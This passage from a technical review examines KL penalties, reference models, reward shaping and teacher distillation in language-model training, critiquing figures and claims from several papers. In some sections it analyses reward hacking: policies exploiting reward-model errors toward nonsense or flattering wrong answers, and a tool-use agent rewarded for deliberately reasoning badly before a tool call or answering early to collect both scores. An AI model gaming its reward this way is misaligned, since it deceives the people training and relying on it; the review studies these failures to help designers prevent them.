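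Margin accuracy is the only column without an overlap, and it is the hardest to interpret. All six figures are well below 50 per cent so, ignoring ties, each reward would be more accurate with its sign reversed. Three different potentials also have the same figure, 30.23, which would be a strange coincidence if Kwon and colleagues measured a separate reward for each. They take the low accuracy of the action-based scores as a sign of conflict with the preference data. By that standard, the potentials also conflict with the data, though less often.

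The six rewards also differ greatly in size. A token probability lies between 0 and 1, so using the highest one as a potential changes the difference between two answers by at most α. Log-probabilities, however, add up over the whole answer. If the teacher averages −1 per token, a 300-token answer and a 200-token answer differ by 100α. At α = 0.7 that is 70, which far outweighs everything else inside σ. When the longer answer is the preferred one, the student learns practically nothing from the pair because its weight in training is close to zero. The log-probability may therefore have done badly because of its size rather than because of what it depended on. Tuning α separately for each reward would help to show which, but Kwon and colleagues describe such a search only for TVKD.

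### How much the benchmark gains show

With the same teacher and student, TVKD scored 3.97 on MT-Bench after training on DPO-MIX-7K, compared with 3.70 for DPO. After training on HelpSteer2, the scores were 3.98 and 3.77. With three other teacher-student pairs, TVKD led DPO by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11. Kwon and colleagues report one figure for each method, with no repeated runs or error bars, so we can't tell how much of a 0.1 lead is due to chance. The larger leads of 0.27 and 0.21 are more persuasive, particularly since they come from two datasets.

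TVKD's apparent lead over DPO on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of standard tests, is mostly an artefact. After training on DPO-MIX-7K, TVKD averaged 41.6 per cent and DPO 35.5. About four fifths of that gap comes from one test, TruthfulQA, on which DPO scored 0.6 per cent and every other student scored between 27 and 30. The two much larger teachers also scored below 5 per cent on it, which looks like a fault in the scoring. After training on HelpSteer2, where DPO's TruthfulQA score was normal, TVKD averaged 41.4 per cent and DPO 41.2.

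TVKD may also differ from DPO in a second way. The main text omits π_ref, the starting model, from the TVKD loss for simplicity, and an appendix restores it. If the experiments used the version without π_ref, the comparison with DPO mixes the effect of the teacher with the effect of dropping π_ref.

These benchmarks measure whether a student writes better answers after a limited amount of training, not whether its optimal policy stays the same. A student can improve while its optimal policy changes, as the offset experiments suggest, and it can also get worse without such a change. Testing policy invariance requires a task whose best policy is known, like the four-cell grid that exposed the error in dynamic potential-based advice. For language models, an experimenter could fix a small set of answers with known rewards, generate preferences from them, and check which answer the student favours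 after training to convergence.

The results also depend on the teacher. On HelpSteer2, a student whose teacher had learned only from examples of good answers, with no preference training, scored 3.73, slightly below plain DPO's 3.77. Kwon and colleagues warn that an inaccurate value function could lead to suboptimal policies. If the potential met the terminal condition, such errors would have no effect in DPO.

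Their comparison also leaves out the action-based score with the best theoretical case, the log-ratio between the teacher after preference training and the same teacher before it. As in the earlier case of a reference trained from a base model, adding this log-ratio doesn't reorder the answers if the teacher learned the right reward. ADPA, a rival method in the main experiments, uses this kind of log-ratio. It beat DPO in AlpacaEval comparisons on both datasets. On MT-Bench, it scored slightly higher than DPO on DPO-MIX-7K (3.73 against 3.70) and lower on HelpSteer2 (3.57 against 3.77). ADPA also trains on answers that the student writes, so its results don't isolate the effect of the log-ratio, but they show that a student can do reasonably well with a signal that depends on the action.

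## Reference log-probabilities in reinforcement learning of language models

Designers who add a teacher's scores to the reward to speed up learning usually want to leave the optimal policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's preferences, they use a reference model to change it. A KL penalty of weight β adds β log π_ref to the reward for every token, where π_ref is the probability the reference model gives that token. Designers include the penalty because they don't trust the learned reward enough to maximise it.

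### What the penalty protects against

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Those errors tend to be worst on text unlike the reward model's training data.

Suppose a reward model gives ordinary good answers 1.0 and, by mistake, gives one string of nonsense 3.0. The reference is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely to write a good answer as to write the nonsense. Under the KL-regularised optimum, the odds of nonsense against a good answer are then

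$$e^{2/\beta-100}$$

so the switch comes at β = 0.02. With a penalty slightly above that weight, the optimal policy practically never writes the nonsense, and slightly below it, the policy writes little else.

The penalty protects much less against errors in text that the reference model often produces. If 30 per cent of its answers are flattering but wrong, the rest are good, and the reward model overrates the flattering ones by 0.5, the optimal policy gives flattering answers 98 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, which is five times the weight needed to rule out the nonsense.

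The reference also supplies things the reward model may not measure well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fluency, instruction-following and a general sense of which responses are reasonable.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley proposed a Bayesian reading of the penalty in 2022. The optimum is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), where π_ref acts as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In the earlier choice between A and B, the reference gives A prior odds of 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, the reward difference of 0.2 counts as evidence of about 7.4 to 1 in favour of A, which gives the 45 per cent found earlier. On this reading, dropping the reference's log-probabilities means treating any difference in reward as infinitely strong evidence. The reading doesn't determine how much evidence a unit of reward should count as, so it doesn't determine which β a designer should use.

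### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of, say, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program can have bugs, but it doesn't become less reliable merely because the text is unlike the reference model's. This removes much of the reason for the penalty, and some recipes drop it, including DAPO, a widely used one from 2025. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that some methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes to the policy, while other work suggests that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

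The formula for the optimum shows what is at stake. With a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole answer, the penalty lets the optimal policy multiply the reference's odds of success by e^(1/β):

| β | Factor | Optimal success rate if the reference succeeds once in 1,000 tries | If it succeeds once in a billion tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28 | 2.7% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | below 0.001% |
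| 0.1 | 22,000 | 96% | 0.002% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | above 99.99% | 99% |

A small β therefore barely lowers the optimal policy's accuracy on problems that the reference model sometimes solves. But it can still prevent the optimal policy from solving problems that the reference model almost never solves, where training could improve accuracy the most.

Among correct answers, the optimal policy keeps the reference's proportions at any positive β. If the reference solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by geometry, so does the optimal policy. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches giving only correct answers, still in those proportions. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes β = 0 as rewarding the task alone. The proportions then no longer affect the objective, so a policy that always gives the same correct solution to a problem scores as well as one that gives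 twenty different correct solutions.

If the reference can already solve a problem occasionally, the objection to a small penalty has to be about training, not the optimum. *VIMPO* (2026) trains a language model of about 4 billion parameters on mathematics with a fixed β and a frozen reference. It raises such an objection to its own method, noting that the reference may be a useful guide early in training, but that further improvement later may require the model to leave the region where the reference is informative. The paper suggests changing β during training or updating the reference.

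### What happens when the weight changes

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters at six penalty weights β between 0.001 and 0.3, and compared the penalty with replay, which saves correct solutions found during training and trains the model on them again. The table gives the results at β = 0.3. Pass@8 is the probability that at least one of eight answers is correct, and the other score measures how varied the model's solutions are.

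| | KL penalty: diversity | KL penalty: pass@8 | Replay: diversity | Replay: pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | 0.931 | 0.825 | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | 0.099 | 0.207 | 0.039 | 0.816 |

In PantryPlan, the untrained model already had a diversity of 0.91, and the penalty preserved it without lowering accuracy relative to replay. In MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty weight solved only about a fifth of the problems in eight tries, while the model trained with replay solved about four fifths. The formula predicts this for a starting model that rarely succeeds, since at β = 0.3 the odds of success can rise only 28-fold, but that explanation is a guess because training may also have stopped short of its optimum. The study also measured diversity instead of distance from the reference, and replay is not the same as training without a penalty. Despite these limitations,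 MathIR is the clearest case here of a reference limiting a model's performance.

A frozen reference is not the only option. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening the penalty over time. One replaces the reference with the current policy at intervals, and the other keeps the first reference but lowers the weight to β/i in the i-th interval. If training converges each time, both have the same optimum:

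$$\pi_i \propto \pi_1\,e^{\,i\,r/\beta}$$

The schedule performed better than a fixed β, and resetting the reference performed better still. According to the paper, a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty for moving away from the original reference does not. Since the two methods have the same optimum, the difference must come from how training approaches it.

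The study also varied the number of steps between resets for a 1-billion-parameter model learning to summarise. More steps gave a better trade-off between distance from the reference and gold reward, a separate score that stands in for true quality. The distance helps reveal exploitation of the learned reward, because that reward can keep rising as the policy moves away from the reference while the gold reward stalls.

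Matrenok and colleagues vary the weight across problems instead of over time. They ask which policy is best if the model gets k attempts and only the best one counts. For rewards of 1 and 0, the answer is the ordinary KL-regularised optimum with a different weight for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}$$

Here p* is the optimal policy's chance of success on one attempt. With k = 4, the effective penalty coefficient is 250β on a problem that this policy solves 90 per cent of the time, and about β/3 on one that it solves 10 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate further on easy problems adds little reward, so the penalty can keep the model close to the reference there with little loss of reward.

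The experiments used two models, with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on a harder set, AIME 2026. Ordinary training (k = 1) helped most when the model had a single attempt, and its advantage shrank with more attempts. Training with k above 1 usually improved single-attempt results less but did better with many attempts. Most of the dispute is about a single β for all problems, which may therefore be too strong on some problems and too weak on others.

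### Where the reference's scores enter the gradient

All of this assumes that the program really trains the policy towards the penalised objective. Whether it does depends on where the programmer puts the log-ratio. The correct gradient of the KL divergence is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\;\nabla\log\pi(a)\right]$$

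A program computes this gradient by treating each sampled token's log-ratio as a constant and subtracting it from the reward. The reference model's log-probabilities then determine how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability.

The other way is to add the sampled log-ratio to the loss and let the software differentiate it. But π_ref doesn't depend on the parameters in training, so its derivative is zero:

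$$\nabla\left[\log\pi(a)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\right]=\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

The reference's log-probability no longer appears. The remaining term lowers the probability of whichever token the model sampled, and these changes average to zero if the model samples from its own exact probabilities.

If a policy chooses A and B equally often, and the reference chooses A one time in ten, the policy should move towards B. The table shows the gradient with respect to the logit of A, where a positive number means that training lowers that logit.

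| Use of the sample | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Log-ratio in the loss | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the reference instead took A nine times in ten, the averages in the first and last rows would change sign, as they should, but the middle row would not change.

K3 is another estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref). It equals ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref(a)/π(a). Its gradient is (1 − ρ)∇log π(a), which still depends on the reference's probability. Averaged over actions sampled from the policy, this is the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). It differs in size from the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) but also pulls the policy towards the reference.

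*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared such choices in language-model training. One of them, putting K3 in the loss, became popular through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The gradient was biased with either K3 or the plain log-ratio in the loss, but training was stable with K3 and unstable with the log-ratio. Two programs with the same stated penalty and β can therefore behave quite differently, and experiments on β are hard to compare unless they specify the estimator and its placement.

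Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed this for their own training runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They flipped a coin to decide whether to reward each answer, and some language models still got much better at arithmetic. One OLMo-2 checkpoint started at 13.5 per cent accuracy and gained 26.8 points on average over eight runs, although four runs produced most of that gain. In the random-reward runs, the loss included the log-ratio to the starting model, with β = 0.01.

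The reward could not guide the model, and neither could the reference. Mao and colleagues point out that changing the reference's values alone would not change the gradient update, and they decline to interpret β as a force towards the reference. The leftover pushes may not cancel exactly, though, because the researchers sampled with a method that leaves out unlikely tokens and averaged over answers of different lengths. Their runs with correct rewards used β = 0, so those runs are slightly less comparable with the others.

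### A teacher next to a task reward

On-policy distillation normally puts the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_T), the student's log-probability minus the teacher's, in the reward. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the standard practice is to treat this log-ratio as a constant and get the exact gradient of the divergence at each token.

*Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how closely this is related to RLHF. For any reference model,

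$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

so imitating the teacher is the same as maximising the teacher's log-ratio to the reference under a KL penalty to that reference. The reference cancels, and the optimum is the teacher itself. A student trained this way can at best equal its teacher.

Adding a task reward removes that limit. If the student maximises the task reward minus λ times its divergence from the teacher, the optimum is proportional to π_T exp(Q/λ), and the teacher has simply taken the place of the reference. The table of success rates then applies with λ instead of β and the teacher's success rate instead of the reference's. A teacher that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries leaves room for a student that solves it 96 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1, but only 2.7 per cent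 at λ = 0.3. (This holds if the student is penalised for the whole answer's divergence. Methods that use only each token's immediate score, like those that Cui and colleagues studied, don't have this optimum in general.)

During training, a good teacher can also point the student in a bad direction. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works out when a small step towards the teacher raises the task reward. The change depends on

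$$\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi(a)},\;Q^{\pi}(s,a)\right)$$

where Q^π is the value of continuing as the student, not as the teacher. Suppose a student chooses evenly between an elegant proof, which it completes 20 per cent of the time, and a pedestrian one, which it completes 60 per cent of the time. The teacher is good at elegant proofs and chooses them 80 per cent of the time. The covariance is about −0.14. If the student copied the teacher's choice without the teacher's skill, its success rate would fall from 40 to 28 per cent. The condition resembles the one that Setlur and colleagues found for provers, whose advantages must not conflict too much with the student's own.

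Two methods from 2026 use the verifier to decide when to use the teacher's signal. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) averages log π_T − log π_θ, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, over each answer's tokens. It trains on a correct answer only if this average is positive, and on a wrong answer only if it is negative. This removes the most obvious contradictions between the teacher and the verifier, but it may also be wasteful. On text the student has written, the expected log-ratio at each token is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Many correct answers will therefore have a negative average even when the teacher is good, and the filter discards them.

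Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, also use the verifier to decide when to trust the teacher's scores. They warn that a teacher can prefer plausible wrong solutions and penalise correct ones that take a different route, which may erase useful abilities the student already had. With answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, their method beat plain distillation by 2.9 points and an earlier selective method by 4.9. With longer answers, it beat the untrained student by 8.2 points. None of these figures compares the student with its teacher, so they are evidence that filtering helps but not that the student overcame its teacher's limits.

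PRIME, a method from 2025, trains a second language model π_φ on answers that a verifier has marked correct or incorrect, so that β log(π_φ/π_ref), summed over an answer's tokens, predicts whether the answer is correct. PRIME then rewards each token with its term in that sum, in addition to the verifier's reward for the finished answer. The sum is the predicted log-odds that the answer is correct, so a predicted probability of 90 per cent gives a sum of about 2.2, and 50 per cent gives 0.

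These totals don't cancel, but they agree with the task to the extent that the predictions are right. A wrong answer that looks right would score too high. PRIME therefore keeps training π_φ on the policy's latest answers, which can correct such mistakes as the policy starts to exploit them, whereas a frozen teacher can't be corrected this way. But this also changes the objective during training, so a proof about a fixed reward no longer applies.

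### A log-ratio to an earlier checkpoint

Li and colleagues used a reward of the same form, log π_SFT − log π_half, with the fine-tuned model as the teacher and its halfway checkpoint as the reference. They used this reward alone, so their experiments show what the log-ratio can do without a task reward from a verifier.

The student starts as a copy of π_SFT but can improve on it, because the reward favours whatever became more likely in the second half of fine-tuning. Suppose the halfway checkpoint chose a good phrase 50 per cent of the time and the final model chooses it 60 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1 to the final model, the new optimal policy is proportional to π_SFT²/π_half, so it chooses the phrase 69 per cent of the time. The reward also extends harmful trends, such as a bad habit that was becoming more common during fine-tuning.

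The trained students did beat their teachers in most comparisons, as described earlier, and three further experiments help to explain why. The first paid the same total reward in one sum at the end of the text instead of token by token. On token sequences without discounting, the two versions have the same optimal policy. Even so, paying by token won in all 12 comparisons, which covered four models and three benchmarks. For the Mistral model it made the difference between improvement and decline:

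| Mistral-7B, win rate against the fine-tuned model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at each token | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Same total at the end | 46.6% | 49.8% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that token scores can help by making it easier to learn which tokens mattered, without changing the optimum. For the other three models, the gap was much smaller, between 0.6 and 5.8 points.

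The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. Li and colleagues used the reward log π_SFT plus V(s) − V(s′), computing the values from the model's logits and, as they write the reward, subtracting no checkpoint. If the value is zero when the text ends, this reward has the same optimal policy as log π_SFT alone, since the added terms are a potential difference. But the version with the values won between 51.8 and 63.5 per cent of comparisons, and it beat the raw log-probabilities by 8 to 14 points on every model and benchmark. Either the values made learning easier or the network's final value wasn't zero and changed the objective, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

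The third experiment varied the checkpoint, and one from halfway through fine-tuning worked best. An earlier checkpoint made the rewards large and noisy, and a later one was so similar to the final model that little signal remained. Of the discount factors tested, which ranged from 0.93 to 1, a factor of 1 (no discounting) performed best.

Li and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method, but it is weak. If training raises the return under the log-ratio by m, the return under the true reward rises by at least

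$$m-2H\max|r-\hat r|$$

where H is the number of tokens and r̂ is the log-ratio reward. For a 500-token answer with errors of up to 0.01 per token, the second term is 10, so the guarantee says nothing until the log-ratio return has risen by more than that.

### Token rewards that keep the potential form

A designer who wants token-level feedback without moving the optimum can still use a potential. *Length Value Model* trains a model, LenVM, to predict how much text remains. It charges a small cost for each token, so that the value of a state with ℓ tokens to go is

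$$V=-(1-\gamma^{\ell})$$

With γ = 0.999, the value V is −0.63 when 1,000 tokens remain and −0.10 when 100 remain. The paper distinguishes two uses of V. Adding the length cost to the task reward changes the objective, which is appropriate if the designer wants shorter answers. Using V as a potential, with zero at the end of the text, rewards tokens that bring the end closer but adds the same total reward to every answer to a prompt.

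The second use is still a proposal, since the paper applies LenVM only when generating text and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. It also warns that the predicted length depends on the policy that generates the text. If LenVM keeps learning alongside the policy, the potential changes during training and the standard guarantee no longer applies directly. The recommended remedy is to train LenVM first and then freeze it. Its predictions then become less accurate as the policy changes, but errors in a fixed potential don't change the optimal policy.

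The guarantee also requires the task and the shaping term to use the same discount γ, as the paper states, but designers often train language models without discounting. If the task has no discount and the shaping term uses γ = 0.999, a small part of each potential fails to cancel. Because these potentials are negative, what remains adds up to a bonus of about 0.37 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 for an answer of 100. The shaping term would then reward longer answers, although it was meant to mark progress towards the end of the text.

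GRPO normally adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average and applies the result to every token in the answer. A potential-based term that satisfies the terminal condition has the same undiscounted total for every answer to a prompt, so subtracting the average removes it. As with DPO, a perfectly invariant term therefore has no effect. It can help only if the training method evaluates tokens separately.

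*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a potential difference with GRPO. The added term does have an effect, which suggests that something doesn't cancel. The agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge a picture. It must give an answer just before the tool call and again after reasoning about the result. Each answer scores 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the call is the second score minus the first, so a call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2.

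They interpret the two scores as potentials and cite the theorem on policy invariance. But the theorem applies only when the reward includes every change in potential, from the start of the episode to a final state with potential zero, and their reward includes only the middle step. This step adds the score after the call and subtracts the score before it. Adding the score after the call mostly repeats the reward for the final answer and is harmless. Subtracting the score before the call penalises the agent for already being right before it uses the tool.

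If we treat the term as an ordinary reward with Feng and colleagues' weight of 0.15, an agent that is right from the start gets 1, and an agent that starts wrong and then corrects its answer with the tool gets 1.3. The optimal policy would therefore reason badly on purpose before each tool call. Feng and colleagues show that using the difference between the two scores resists a related trick, where the agent writes its answer early to raise both. Their argument doesn't cover an agent that lowers only the first score.

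They call the theorem a soundness argument, not a guarantee of invariance for the whole method, because they normalise the differences within each group of answers and apply the result to whole trajectories, and because the agent's answers only approximate the value of a state. Normalisation makes the same tool call worth different amounts depending on the rest of the group. In a group of eight where one call earns 2 and the rest earn 0, that call's normalised score is about 2.6. If four calls earn 2, each one's score is 1.

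The agent, trained from a 7-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, averaged 68.1 per cent over 12 benchmarks, against 63.7 for the best comparable agent. Its answers became shorter during training, from about 720 tokens to 640, which doesn't suggest that it was inventing mistakes to correct. The small weight may have helped, and so may a rule that gives no credit for tool calls that made no difference.

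When Feng and colleagues replaced the difference between the two scores with their sum, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 67.5 per cent. With the sum, the agent's task reward rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to the agent writing its answer early to collect both scores. Neither the sum nor the difference preserves the optimal policy, so both could mislead the agent, though the difference misled it less in this experiment.
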